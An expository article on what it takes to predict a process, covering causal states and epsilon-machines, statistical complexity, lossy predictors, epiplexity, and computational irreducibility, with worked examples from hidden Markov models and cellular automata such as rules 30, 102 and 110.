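# When a process can be predicted by small separate models, and when it is computationally irreducible

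## What it takes to predict a process: memory, steps and parts

A process here means a sequence of observations over time, together with the probabilities of all possible sequences. Examples are daily rainfall readings, the letters of a text and the tosses of a coin. A predictor uses the observations so far to give probabilities for what comes next. For some processes, a small predictor does this as well as any predictor could, and it may even split into nearly independent parts. For others, the only known way to find later states is to work through the earlier ones. Physicists, computer scientists and, more recently, people who study neural networks have tried to say what separates the two kinds. Part of their disagreement comes from treating three questions as one.

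Predicting a process raises three questions. The first, about memory, is how much of the past a predictor must store. The second, about steps, is how much computing lies between the stored information and the forecast. The third, about parts, is whether the work divides into modules. A module is a part that one can update knowing only a small set of signals from the rest. A process can be easy to predict in one of these respects and hard in another, as four small examples will show once some terms are defined.

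### Uncertainty, hidden states and beliefs

A process can have uncertainty that no predictor can remove. Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. If an observation takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). This is 1 bit for a fair coin, about 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and zero for a certain outcome. The entropy rate of a process is the uncertainty per symbol that remains once an observer knows the whole past. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020), in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, define it as the entropy of a block of symbols divided by the block's length, in the limit of very long blocks. More memory or a faster computer can reduce a predictor's uncertainty to the entropy rate but not below it. The entropy rate does not measure how much work it takes to reach that limit.

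Generating a process is easier than predicting it, because a generator only has to produce sequences with the right frequencies, while a predictor has to give the exact probabilities of every continuation. In *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017) worked out how much memory each needs for sequences of 0s and 1s in which the next symbol depends only on the last. For example, if a coin repeats its last result 51 per cent of the time, its tosses look fair, and knowing the last one lowers the uncertainty about the next by only 0.0003 bits. Yet the best predictor has to store that last toss, which takes a full bit. It needs the full bit however small the bias, and only at exactly 50 per cent does it need no memory. The smallest generator of the same biased tosses needs less than a bit.

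A hidden Markov model is a common kind of generator, with unseen states that change at random and emit the observed symbols. Suppose one has two states, A and B. From A it either emits a 0 and stays, or emits a 1 and moves to B, each with probability one half. From B it always emits a 1 and returns to A. The output consists of runs of 0s of any length, with an even number of 1s between them. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2025), in *Taxonomy of Prediction*, call this the Even process and note that no fixed number of recent symbols is enough to predict it. The next symbol depends on whether the current run of 1s is odd or even so far. A predictor can keep track of this with one bit of memory, but to work it out from past symbols it would have to look back to the last 0, which could be any distance away.

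The observer sees the symbols and not the states, so the best summary of the past is a belief state: the observer's probabilities over the hidden states, given the symbols so far. To update it, take each state's current probability, multiply it by the chance of emitting the observed symbol and moving to each possible next state, add up what arrives at each state, and rescale so that the total is one. In symbols,

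b′ = b T(x) / (b T(x) **1**),

where b is the row of current probabilities, T(x) is the table of chances of emitting x while moving from one state to another, and **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of seeing x at all.

In the long run, the Even process spends two thirds of its time in A and one third in B, so an observer who has seen no symbols starts with the belief (2/3, 1/3). The probability that the machine starts in A, emits a 1 and moves to B is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and the probability that it starts in B, emits a 1 and moves to A is 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. Dividing each by their total, 2/3, gives the belief after a first 1, which is (1/2, 1/2). A second 1 puts 1/2 on A and 1/4 on B, which rescales to the starting belief, (2/3, 1/3). A 0 can only come from A, and the machine stays there, so the first 0 moves the belief to (1, 0), and the observer knows the state from then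 on. The machine makes a random choice only in A, which is two thirds of the time, and each choice is between two equally likely symbols, so the entropy rate is 2/3 of a bit per symbol.

In the Even process, the current state and the emitted symbol together determine the next state. Most hidden Markov models lack this property. Jurgens and Crutchfield explain in their paper on entropy rates that, without it, an observer can typically pass through infinitely many different beliefs about the machine's current state, even if the machine has only a few states.

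We also need to define conditional independence to discuss parts. Two quantities x and y are conditionally independent given a third, z, if P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) P(y | z). An observer who knows z then learns nothing more about x from y. In any correct model, the past and future are conditionally independent given the current state. Conditioning can also make independent quantities dependent. For example, two fair coin tosses are independent, but someone who is told only whether they match can infer either result from the other.

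### A pattern, a coin and a pair of machines

A pattern that repeats every n symbols leaves no uncertainty once the observer knows the position in the cycle. Its best predictor has n states, which take log₂ n bits of memory. That is one bit for simple alternation and about twenty for a period of a million. This counts only the memory needed to track the position, not the fixed table that holds the pattern. Predicting far ahead takes very few steps. To find the symbol a trillion places ahead, the predictor divides a trillion by n, moves ahead by the remainder and looks up the symbol there. Whether the memory divides into parts depends on n. Two counters with periods two and three can track the position in a pattern of period six, each advancing without any signal from the other, but a pattern of period seven can't be split this way.

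Fair coin flips are at the other extreme of uncertainty, with an entropy rate of 1 bit, the maximum for a two-valued symbol. Yet they are also the easiest process to predict as well as possible, because the best predictor has only one state and stores nothing. Its forecast for the trillionth toss is the same as for the next one, and it has no parts to split into separate models.

The third example is a pair of unrelated hidden Markov models running side by side. Each has three states and emits one of three letters at each step, and a recorder writes each pair of letters as a single symbol out of nine. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, build training data for neural networks this way, and nothing in the symbols marks which part came from which machine. An observer who treats the source as one machine must track a belief over nine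 joint states, which takes eight free numbers. But every symbol determines both letters, so the two hidden states stay conditionally independent given the record. The observer can therefore track two separate beliefs, with two free numbers each, without losing any information. For ten such machines, separate beliefs take 20 numbers in total, compared with 59,048 for a joint belief.

Whether the beliefs become entangled depends on what the recorder writes. If it wrote only whether the two letters agreed, the beliefs would become entangled, like those about the two coins, even though the machines would be as unrelated as before.

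The amount of memory needed to predict a process does not show whether that memory can be divided into independent parts. Predicting two unrelated machines, each with three equally likely states that can be identified from its letters, takes log₂ 9 bits in total, about 3.2. A pattern of period nine takes the same amount but cannot be split into smaller independent counters. Forecasting the two machines far ahead takes little computation. Squaring a machine's table of transition probabilities gives the table for two steps, squaring again gives the table for four, and twenty squarings give the table for more than a million.

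### A simple rule with a random-looking pattern

It is the remaining example that makes steps expensive. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, all updated at once by the same rule from their neighbours' values. In the simplest kind, the cells form a row, each is 0 (white) or 1 (black), and the new value depends on the cell and its two immediate neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values. A rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of the eight, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, in *More Cellular Automata*, numbers them by reading the eight outcomes as a binary number. In the standard order, from 111 down to 000, the number 30 is 00011110, and rule 30 is therefore:

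| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both white, the cell takes the colour of its left-hand neighbour. Otherwise, it takes the opposite of that colour.

When Rule 30 starts from one black cell on a white row, the values of the middle cell begin 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 (MathWorld). Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, found that this cell was black 500,025,038 times in the first billion steps, and found no repetition in its values. The colours do repeat along any diagonal at a fixed distance from either edge, with periods that stay very short on the left (Wolfram, *Rule 30*).

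Someone who knows the rule and the starting row has no uncertainty about the middle column, so its entropy rate is zero, as for the repeating pattern. The remaining difficulty is computation. Running the rule for n steps takes on the order of n² cell updates, or a trillion for the millionth value. Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether finding the nth value always takes an effort at least proportional to n. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) leaves that question open, but shows that a finite machine that reads the binary digits of the step number, lowest digit first, and outputs the colour would need at least 8,191 states. By contrast, the nth term of the Thue–Morse sequence is 0 or 1 according to whether n has an even or odd number of 1s in binary. The sequence never repeats, but a machine of this kind can find any term with only two states.

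Here a predictor can trade memory against steps. It might store the whole current row, which widens by two cells at every step, and do one round of updates per forecast. Or it might store only the step number and recompute everything from the beginning.

The automaton also shows that dividing a process into parts may do little to help predict it. Every cell is a module in the sense defined above, since updating it takes one bit from each neighbour. But those bits depend on cells further out, so nobody can predict one cell for long while ignoring the others. After n steps, a cell's value can depend on 2n + 1 cells of the starting row.

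An observer who doesn't know rule 30's starting row, and sees only one cell's values over time, can do no better than guess the next value if a fair coin decided the colour of every starting cell. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that, with such a start, any given cell is black with probability exactly one half at every step. This is because rule 30 keeps or flips the left neighbour's colour depending on the other two cells, and the result of a fair coin flip is still fair if it is reversed. Tracing the dependence back to the starting row gives a stronger result. At each step, one starting cell further to the left affects the watched cell for the first time, which makes the new value independent of all the earlier ones. The column is therefore a sequence of fair coin flips, with an entropy rate of 1 bit per step, and its best predictor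 needs no memory or computation. The proof doesn't apply to a start from a single black cell, which involves no randomness. Wolfram (1985), in *Cryptography with Cellular Automata*, proposed a cipher that relies on the difference between an observer who knows the starting row and one who doesn't. The starting row of a ring of cells is the secret key, and the values of one cell over time serve as the random sequence that hides the message.

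### Wolfram's four classes

Rule 30 is one of 256 rules whose behaviour varies widely. In late 1983 Wolfram sorted automata into four classes by looking at thousands of pictures of their evolution from random starting rows. In *Four Classes of Behavior*, he describes class 1 as the rules for which almost every start leads to the same uniform state. Class 2 rules have many possible final states, all made of what he calls simple structures, which stay put or repeat every few steps. Class 3, which includes rule 30, looks random in many respects, though small triangles and similar shapes keep appearing. Class 4 mixes order and randomness, with fairly simple localised structures that move about and interact in complicated ways.

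The classes were first judged by eye, but they also differ in how far a small change spreads, which can be measured. Wolfram (1986) changed a single cell of the starting row and tracked the resulting differences. These die out in class 1, may persist but stay local in class 2, and can spread over an ever-growing region in class 3. Prediction therefore requires none of the starting row in class 1, a fixed neighbourhood in class 2, and more of the row with every step in class 3.

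An automaton's class does not determine how many steps a predictor must take. Rule 90, where a cell's new value is 1 exactly when its two neighbours differ, belongs to class 3. After 1,024 steps, any cell is 1 if the two starting cells 1,024 places to its left and right differ, and 0 if they agree. The same holds for every power of two, with the distance equal to the number of steps. Wolfram also shows a few rare automata, with three colours per cell, whose class depends on the definition used.

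### Four views of the line

Computational mechanics locates the structure of a process in its smallest optimal predictor, which treats two pasts as the same whenever they lead to the same predictions. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (Crutchfield, 2017) traces this research programme to work on chaos and turbulence in the 1970s and 1980s. A process is computationally irreducible, in Wolfram's term, if there is no way to reach a later state substantially faster than by following the process step by step. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025) sets out, across the sciences, the coarse-graining view that merging many detailed states into one can bring out a scale at which new entities interact only weakly and follow laws of their own. On the separability view, which Shai and colleagues put in mathematical form, a process may consist of factors whose belief states an observer can update one at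 a time, using resources that grow with the sum of the factors' sizes instead of the product.

The views differ on whether a coarse description of a process is as good as the full detail for predicting how that coarse description will change, and on how many real prediction problems can be split into separate parts at all. They also lead to different expectations about whether a trained neural network develops parts that match those of the process it predicts, and whether people could find and understand those parts.

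## The smallest optimal predictor of a process

Computational mechanics grew out of work on chaos, in which physicists were trying to recover a system's equations of motion from a series of measurements. Crutchfield recalls that a 1987 method worked well when the researcher happened to choose a mathematical form that suited the system. Otherwise it failed, and the failure did not show where to look for a better form. In *Inferring Statistical Complexity* (1989), Crutchfield and Young avoided this problem by defining a system's states only by the predictions that can be made from them, which doesn't require choosing a form for the equations.

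### Sorting pasts by what may follow them

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, define a causal state as a class of pasts that all give the same probabilities for every future. The causal state that contains a given past is

ε(past) = { past′ : P(future | past′) = P(future | past) for every future }.

To find these classes, one can first group the pasts that give the same probabilities for the next symbol, then split any group whose members give different probabilities for the next two symbols, then the next three, and so on. The epsilon-machine consists of the causal states and, for each state, the probability of each next symbol and the state that symbol leads to. "Causal" here refers only to what regularly follows what, not to what would happen if someone intervened.

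The current causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state. If two pasts give the same probabilities for every future, they give the same probabilities for the futures that begin with a 1, so they still share a causal state after a 1 is added to both. A predictor can therefore update its state as each symbol arrives, without rereading earlier symbols.

Take a process of 0s and 1s in which a 1 never follows a 1, and every other symbol is a fair coin toss. After a 0, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After a 1, it must be 0. Nothing earlier matters, so there are two causal states: A, when the last symbol was 0, and B, when it was 1. Half the visits to A lead to B and every visit to B leads back to A, so the process spends 2/3 of its time in A and 1/3 in B. The statistical complexity, which is the entropy of the causal states, is

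C = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits.

The next symbol is uncertain only in A, where it carries one bit, so the entropy rate is 2/3 × 1 ≈ 0.667 bits.

The past and future of this process share much less information than the 0.918 bits the predictor stores. If an observer knows only that a third of all symbols are 1s, their uncertainty about the next symbol is also 0.918 bits. Knowing the past lowers this to 0.667 bits. Once the next symbol is known, the earlier past does not help predict the symbols after it. The shared information is therefore log₂ 3 − 4/3, or about 0.252 bits. The predictor stores more than three times this amount because it has to track whether the process is in A or B, which often turns out not to matter. If the next symbol is a 0, as it is two thirds of the time, the process is equally likely to have been in A or B, and later symbols give no further evidence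 about which.

Jurgens and Crutchfield call the difference between stored and shared information crypticity. It is 0.667 bits here and zero for the Even process, whose 1s come in even-length runs. The Even process also has two causal states with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and the same entropy rate. But its future always determines its present state, because an even number of 1s before the next 0 means A and an odd number means B, so all 0.918 stored bits are shared. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the shared information never exceeds the statistical complexity, and equals it only when the future determines the causal state.

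### Why no equally good predictor is smaller

The main theorems compare the causal states with every other way of sorting pasts into states. Let S be the causal state, R the state under some other sorting, and H[F | R] the uncertainty that remains about a stretch of the future, F, once R is known.

No rival can predict better than the causal states. A rival state is computed from the past, so it can't contain more information about the future than the past does. The causal state gives exactly the same probabilities as the past that led to it. Hence

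H[F | R] ≥ H[F | past] = H[F | S],

for a stretch of future of any length.

Some rivals predict equally well, but the second theorem shows that none of them uses less memory. If one state of a rival mixed pasts from two causal states, its forecast would average two different sets of probabilities, and the entropy of such an average is always greater than the average of the entropies. In the example above, a predictor that merged A and B would have 0.918 bits of uncertainty per symbol instead of 0.667. So every state of an equally good rival must lie inside a single causal state, apart from pasts whose total probability is zero. The rival state R then determines the causal state, S = g(R), and since a function of a quantity can't have more entropy than the quantity itself, H[S] ≤ H[R]. A predictor that remembers the last two symbols of the example predicts as well as the epsilon-machine, but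 it has three equally likely states (00, 01 and 10) and needs 1.585 bits of memory.

Uniqueness follows from the identity H[S] − H[S | R] = H[R] − H[R | S], where both sides equal the information S and R share. If a rival predicts equally well, H[S | R] = 0. If it is also equally small, H[R] = H[S], so H[R | S] = 0. Each state then determines the other, and the two schemes differ only in the labels of their states.

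These results are about predicting futures of every length. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that someone who cares only about the next few symbols may be able to merge causal states without losing accuracy. The results also compare only predictors, so a generator of the same process can still be smaller, as with the slightly biased coin. The proofs assume discrete symbols, statistics that don't change over time, and exact knowledge of the probabilities. They apply to any sequence that meets these conditions, including a coarse reading of a more detailed system. They place no limit on how long the function ε may take to compute.

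### Small generators with infinitely many causal states

A process generated by a machine with two states can need infinitely many states to predict optimally. Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, study a source that always emits a 0 from state A, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. From B, it either emits a 0 and stays or emits a 1 and returns to A, again with equal probability. The machine is therefore always in A just after a 1, and each further 0 makes it more likely that it has moved to B. After n 0s in a row, the probability that it is in B is n/(n + 1). The probability that the next symbol is a 1 is half of that, so it rises from 0 to 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on towards 1/2. Each count of 0s gives a different forecast and so needs its own causal state. The statistical complexity is only about 2.7 bits, because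 long runs of 0s are rare.

In the paper's three-state example, called mess3, no letter ever reveals the hidden state for certain. The states A, B and C match the letters 0, 1 and 2. In one version, the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.7 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.15 each. The machine then emits the letter that matches its new state with probability 0.6, or either of the other letters with probability 0.2 each. An observer begins with a belief of 1/3 for each state. The first 0 changes this to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). A second 0 gives (0.73, 0.13, 0.13), while a 1 instead gives (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). Because the state is never certain, every earlier letter continues to affect the belief, even if only slightly.

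Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about A, B or C. Seeing a letter moves every point into a smaller, distorted copy of the triangle, displaced towards that letter's corner. When the three moves are applied repeatedly in every possible order, the points that remain form a fractal. Marzen and Crutchfield plotted 21,523,360 beliefs for a second version of mess3, one for each string of up to fifteen letters. To measure the fractal, they covered the triangle with small boxes of side r and counted how many contained a belief. The count grew roughly as (1/r)^1.8 in the first version and (1/r)^1.9 in the second. The exponent is the set's dimension, and a solid triangle would have dimension 2. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) recovered the same kind of pattern from mess3's output alone, and researchers have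 since found approximate copies of it inside trained transformers.

The statistical complexity of mess3 is infinite, but its past and future share at most log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits of information, because the past is linked to the future only through the three hidden states. Marzen and Crutchfield regard such processes as more typical than those with finite predictors.

Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, replace the infinite number with a rate. If the observer records beliefs to a finite precision, the memory is finite, and each halving of the box size adds about d bits, where d is a dimension that weights each box by how often the process visits it. For a two-state generator, there is a simple formula when different letters always lead to separate regions of belief:

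d = (entropy rate) / (average rate at which the letters shrink distances between beliefs).

New symbols spread the beliefs out, and the shrinking reduces the effect of old symbols. If the regions overlap, different pasts can lead to the same belief, and the formula gives only an upper bound.

A process can be easy to predict even when an observer's possible beliefs about it form a complicated set. Jurgens and Crutchfield describe a two-state generator for which these beliefs form a Cantor set, an infinitely finely divided set of points on a line, but every belief gives the same probabilities for the next symbol. The output is a sequence of fair coin flips, which has one causal state. Such cases are rare, and an observer can detect them by checking whether different beliefs lead to different forecasts.

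### Prediction with fewer states

A predictor that gives up a little accuracy may save a great deal of memory. Still and Crutchfield (2007), in *Structure or Noise?*, look for the best compromise by choosing states R that minimise

I[past; R] + β I[past; future | R].

The first term is the information that R keeps about the past. The second is the predictive information lost, meaning the information the past would still provide about the future once R is known. The number β sets the weight of this loss. When β is small, the best solution puts all pasts in one state. As β increases, the states split, and in the limit they become exactly the causal states. *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* (2014) calls the intermediate solutions lossy causal states.

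Still and Crutchfield tried this on the source that counts 0s, using pasts of five symbols and futures of two. Exact prediction over that window takes six states. Smaller models lost the following:

| Number of states | Information kept about the past (bits) | Predictive information lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.92 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1.43 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

The two-state model stores 0.81 bits, the memory needed to record whether the last symbol was a 1. With only this memory, the uncertainty about the next symbol is 0.689 bits, compared with 0.811 for a predictor with no memory and 0.678 for the infinite predictor. Recording whether the last symbol was a 1 therefore gives nearly all the benefit, and the rest of the infinite counter reduces the uncertainty by only about another hundredth of a bit per symbol.

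The size of the saving depends on the process. Marzen and Crutchfield show that if the beliefs have dimension D, the number of states needed to keep the loss below a small amount δ grows no faster than (1/δ)^D. For the first version of mess3, cutting the loss to a tenth may take up to 63 times as many states, or about six more bits of memory. Storing a fixed number of recent symbols instead can take far more memory, especially if the process's dependence on its past fades slowly.

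The amount of data also limits how many states an observer can justify. With N observations, the error in estimating the loss is about 1/√N, and smaller differences in loss can't be distinguished from noise, so the number of states should grow no faster than N^(D/2). For the counting source, the number is expected to grow much more slowly, in proportion to log N, and Marzen and Crutchfield confirmed this on simulated data. In *Optimal Causal Inference* (2007), Crutchfield and Ellison give a method for choosing the number of states from finite data, and find that abrupt changes in the series of approximations mark distinct scales of organisation in a process.

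### A pseudorandom generator

Lossy causal states limit what a predictor can store, but not how much it can compute. This omission matters for a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Wolfram meant his cipher based on rule 30 to work this way.

Suppose 128 random bits set the generator's internal state. At each step, the state changes by a fixed, reversible rule and the generator emits one bit. If no two internal states give the same output, there are 2¹²⁸ equally likely causal states, so the statistical complexity is 128 bits. The whole past output identifies the state, so the entropy rate is zero. By the standards of computational mechanics, the process is perfectly predictable and its predictor is very small.

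A little more than 128 bits of output is normally enough to identify the internal state. But a machine that tested a trillion states per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. If the generator is sound, there is no practical shortcut, and an observer with any realistic computer can do no better than guess. To that observer the process looks like a fair coin, with no memory to store and one bit of uncertainty per symbol. The theory is right that sixteen bytes are enough to predict the sequence, but it leaves out the computation needed to extract them from the output.

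### Measuring structure for a limited observer

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, include that work by limiting how long a predictor may run. Let X be a random set of data. Among all programs that assign probabilities to possible data within time T, take the program P\* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program's probabilities. A longer program lowers the total only if it saves more bits in the second term than it adds to the first. The length of P\* is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that an observer with time T can use. The second term for P\* is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer. Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and very low epiplexity, while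 a simple alternating sequence is low in both.

For a pseudorandom generator that stretches k bits to n, the ordinary entropy of the output is k. Finzi and colleagues prove that for observers limited to polynomial time, the time-bounded entropy is almost n, while the epiplexity stays nearly constant. The output therefore counts as noise under their measure, as it would for a practical observer. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. The result also concerns what happens as the seed gets longer, so it doesn't establish anything about a particular generator with a 128-bit seed.

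Even for an observer with plenty of time, statistical complexity measures the part of a predictor that changes as it runs, while epiplexity measures the part that stays fixed. A repeating pattern of 0s and 1s with a period of a million has a statistical complexity of about 20 bits. If the pattern is arbitrary and there is enough data, its epiplexity is about a million bits, because the predictor's program has to contain the pattern.

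Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. A rough estimate is the area between the curve of the network's prediction error during training and its final error. The area is small if the network learns nothing or learns everything at once, and large if it keeps improving for a long time. A stricter method trains one network on the output of another and adds up the bits needed to describe how their predictions differ. This method gives an explicit description of the trained network, but usually takes two to ten times as long. The rough estimates were typically several times larger, though the two methods tended to rank datasets similarly. Both depend on what networks can learn, so neither rules out a shorter program.

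In one experiment, networks had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a cellular automaton, given the starting row. They quickly learned rule 15, whose behaviour is periodic, so its time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both low. They made no progress on rule 30, so its time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and its epiplexity was near zero. For rule 54, which Finzi and colleagues place in Wolfram's class 4, the error fell slowly throughout training, which gave a high epiplexity. All three rules take eight bits to write down, so the differences come from what a limited observer can learn about their long-term effects.

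More computing can also reduce the measured structure. Finzi and colleagues compared a network that predicted a later state of rule 54 directly with one that could write out the intermediate rows. With little computing, the direct network did better, and its epiplexity rose as it was given more. Beyond a certain amount, the step-by-step network suddenly did better, and the epiplexity of the best model dropped sharply. The direct network probably had to learn many moving patterns and the results of their collisions, while the step-by-step network had learned the short rule and could apply it repeatedly. Finzi and colleagues expect this reversal to be unusual in natural data, where models can seldom find a simple underlying rule.

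Their experiments also show a computational version of the gap between generating and predicting. They ran rule 30 for four steps from random rows of 32 cells, hid some of the starting cells, and trained networks to predict the result from the rest. Producing the data takes only the rule, but predicting it requires inferring the hidden cells from the part of the result already seen, and the computation this took grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. Epiplexity grew too, as the networks learned procedures that were not in the program that made the data.

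The order of the data also affects how hard it is to predict. Chess games were harder for networks to predict when the final position came before the moves than when it came after them, but the networks trained in this order acquired more structure. They were later better at judging which side was ahead, though no better at chess puzzles. In computational mechanics, too, a process can need different amounts of memory when read forwards and backwards. Jurgens and Crutchfield note that one direction may have finitely many causal states while the other has infinitely many.

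The proven results about epiplexity are so far much weaker than the measurements. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, but their argument doesn't identify any data for which it does. Their estimates for text are far larger than this bound. With the same computing budget, text had more epiplexity than chess games, and chess games had more than small images. Over 99 per cent of the information in the images looked random. A follow-up, *Compositional Objectives* (2026), studies an eigenvalue-based approximation of epiplexity that a network can be trained to increase. When the sum of the eigenvalues is fixed, the approximation favours more equal eigenvalues, so a high score may partly reflect an even spread.

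### Smallest does not mean modular or easy to read

The smallest optimal predictor may not divide into modules, and people may not be able to understand it. Shalizi and Crutchfield want an account of pattern to include an explicit breakdown into parts, and they show that the epsilon-machine has an algebra describing how the effects of successive symbols combine. But this algebra doesn't guarantee that the machine can be split into parts that a predictor can update separately.

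The theorems do not identify such parts, even when they exist. For example, ten independent copies of the process in which a 1 never follows a 1 can be recorded together as one sequence of ten-digit symbols. The epsilon-machine for this sequence has 1,024 causal states and a statistical complexity of 9.18 bits. Someone who knew about the ten copies could describe each state with ten yes-or-no answers, one for each copy. But the epsilon-machine is equally valid if its states are numbered from 1 to 1,024 in random order, and its table then hides the ten simple parts.

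In other cases the smallest predictor cannot be split into separate parts, but a slightly larger one can. Suppose a display shows two fresh random digits at each step, each 0 or 1, and a lamp. The lamp is off if both previous digits were 0, on if both were 1, and decided by a coin toss if they differed. Only the number of 1s matters for prediction, so there are three causal states, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 and a statistical complexity of 1.5 bits. Updating this count requires reading both digits, and three states cannot be split into two smaller independent sets. A predictor that stores the two digits separately needs 2 bits and forecasts the lamp equally well. Each half of it needs to read only one digit to update.

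## Processes with no shortcut to their future

Computational mechanics measures how much a predictor must remember, but not how long it must calculate, which is the subject of Wolfram's thesis. In papers from the mid-1980s, and at length in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he argued that many systems have no shortcut, so that finding their state after n steps takes about as much computation as running all n steps. Many systems in physics do have shortcuts. For a planet orbiting a lone star, a formula gives its position a million years from now with about as much computation as its position next week. Wolfram regards these systems as special cases, which physicists know best because their mathematics could handle them.

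Wolfram treats every process, natural or artificial, as a computation. To outrun a process, a predictor would have to compute in a more powerful way than the process does, and he conjectures that this is almost never possible. Under his principle of computational equivalence, nearly every process whose behaviour isn't obviously simple could, from a suitable starting state, carry out any computation that a computer can. A predictor would then have no advantage over the process. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, objects that Wolfram neither proved this formally nor explained exactly how to count the steps. Other researchers have since worked out a definition and proved part of what the thesis needs for one automaton, rule 110.

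### Two rules that differ in one entry

In rule 102, a cell's new value is 1 exactly when the cell and its right-hand neighbour differ, an operation called exclusive-or. The rule has the same kind of shortcut as rule 90. Applying it twice combines the cell, its neighbour twice, and the cell two places to the right. The neighbour's two copies cancel, so the value after two steps depends only on the starting cells at distances 0 and 2. By the same reasoning, only distances 0 and 4 matter after four steps, and only 0 and 1,024 after 1,024 steps. To find one cell's value after 1,024 steps, a simulation would update 1,024 cells in the first step, 1,023 in the next, and so on down to one, for a total of 524,800 updates, whereas the shortcut needs only the values of two starting cells.

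For other numbers of steps, the predictor writes the number as a sum of powers of two. Since 1,000 is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, a cell's value after 1,000 steps depends on 2⁶ = 64 starting cells. After 1,023 steps it depends on all 1,024 cells within reach, but the predictor still only has to check whether an odd number of them are 1s.

Changing one of the eight entries in rule 102's table gives rule 110. When a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both 1 and its left-hand neighbour is 0, rule 102 gives 0 and rule 110 gives 1. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) describes rule 110 in two instructions: a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. The cancellation behind rule 102's shortcut no longer works with the changed entry, and no comparable shortcut is known for rule 110.

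### What "no shortcut" means exactly

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, looked for a definition to fit Wolfram's idea. Taken literally, the idea is too strict, because it requires that nobody can find state n without first finding all the earlier states. A program could simulate the photographic negative of every row and swap black and white only at the end. It would reach state n without writing down any of the automaton's own earlier rows, but it would not be a shortcut.

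A process is computationally irreducible if no single program can find state n, for every n, faster than the process reaches it. Two measures of complexity have been rejected as tests for this. The first is the length of the shortest program that produces the nth row of a cellular automaton. This length also grows for an automaton that just adds a black cell at each end of the row, which is easy to predict. The second is the time needed to produce the row from its shortest description. This fails when each state is a single yes or no, because printing either answer is quick.

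One definition of computational irreducibility starts with an enumerating machine, a program that receives n and writes out the states E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ in order. Let T(n) be the time taken by the fastest such program, ignoring constant factors. For rule 30 started from one black cell, T(n) grows as n².

A program counts as an approximation of an enumerating machine if, on the way to its result, it writes down data r₁, r₂, … from which one fixed conversion program can recover E₁, E₂, … in turn. The time F(n) that each conversion takes must satisfy

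F(n) = o(T(n)/n),

which means that F(n) becomes a vanishing fraction of the average cost of one simulated step. A process is computationally irreducible if every program that computes Eₙ for all n is an approximation in this sense. Any successful predictor must therefore follow roughly the same path as the process.

Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no program can compute an irreducible process faster than simulation by more than a constant factor. If a process is irreducible, any program that computes every Eₙ writes down the data rᵢ along the way. Adding a step that converts each rᵢ into Eᵢ turns the program into an enumerating machine, which must take at least about T(n). The n conversions together take only a vanishing fraction of T(n), so the original program must also take at least about T(n). The converse does not hold, because a process that is impossible to speed up might still have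 an equally slow method that avoids its intermediate states. Zwirn and Delahaye would not call such a process irreducible.

The time limit in this definition is too tight for the automata that inspired it. For rule 30, T(n)/n is proportional to n, and swapping the colours of a row also takes time proportional to n, so even the row with its colours swapped does not count as an approximation. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, therefore let the conversion take as long as an average step of the fastest possible program, up to a constant factor. He pointed out that a stricter limit would not leave time to write out the row. He also allowed the intermediate data to vary with n, and required the program to mark each intermediate result with a special symbol to make clear which results count.

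The revision also distinguishes two strengths of irreducibility. Zwirn calls a function strongly irreducible if every program must follow the path for every n, and irreducible if it must do so for infinitely many n. Suppose that f is strongly irreducible, and that g equals f at odd numbers and 1 at even numbers. Half the values of g need no work, but the rest are as hard to find as those of f. For a function like g, the limit on speed also applies to infinitely many values but not to all of them.

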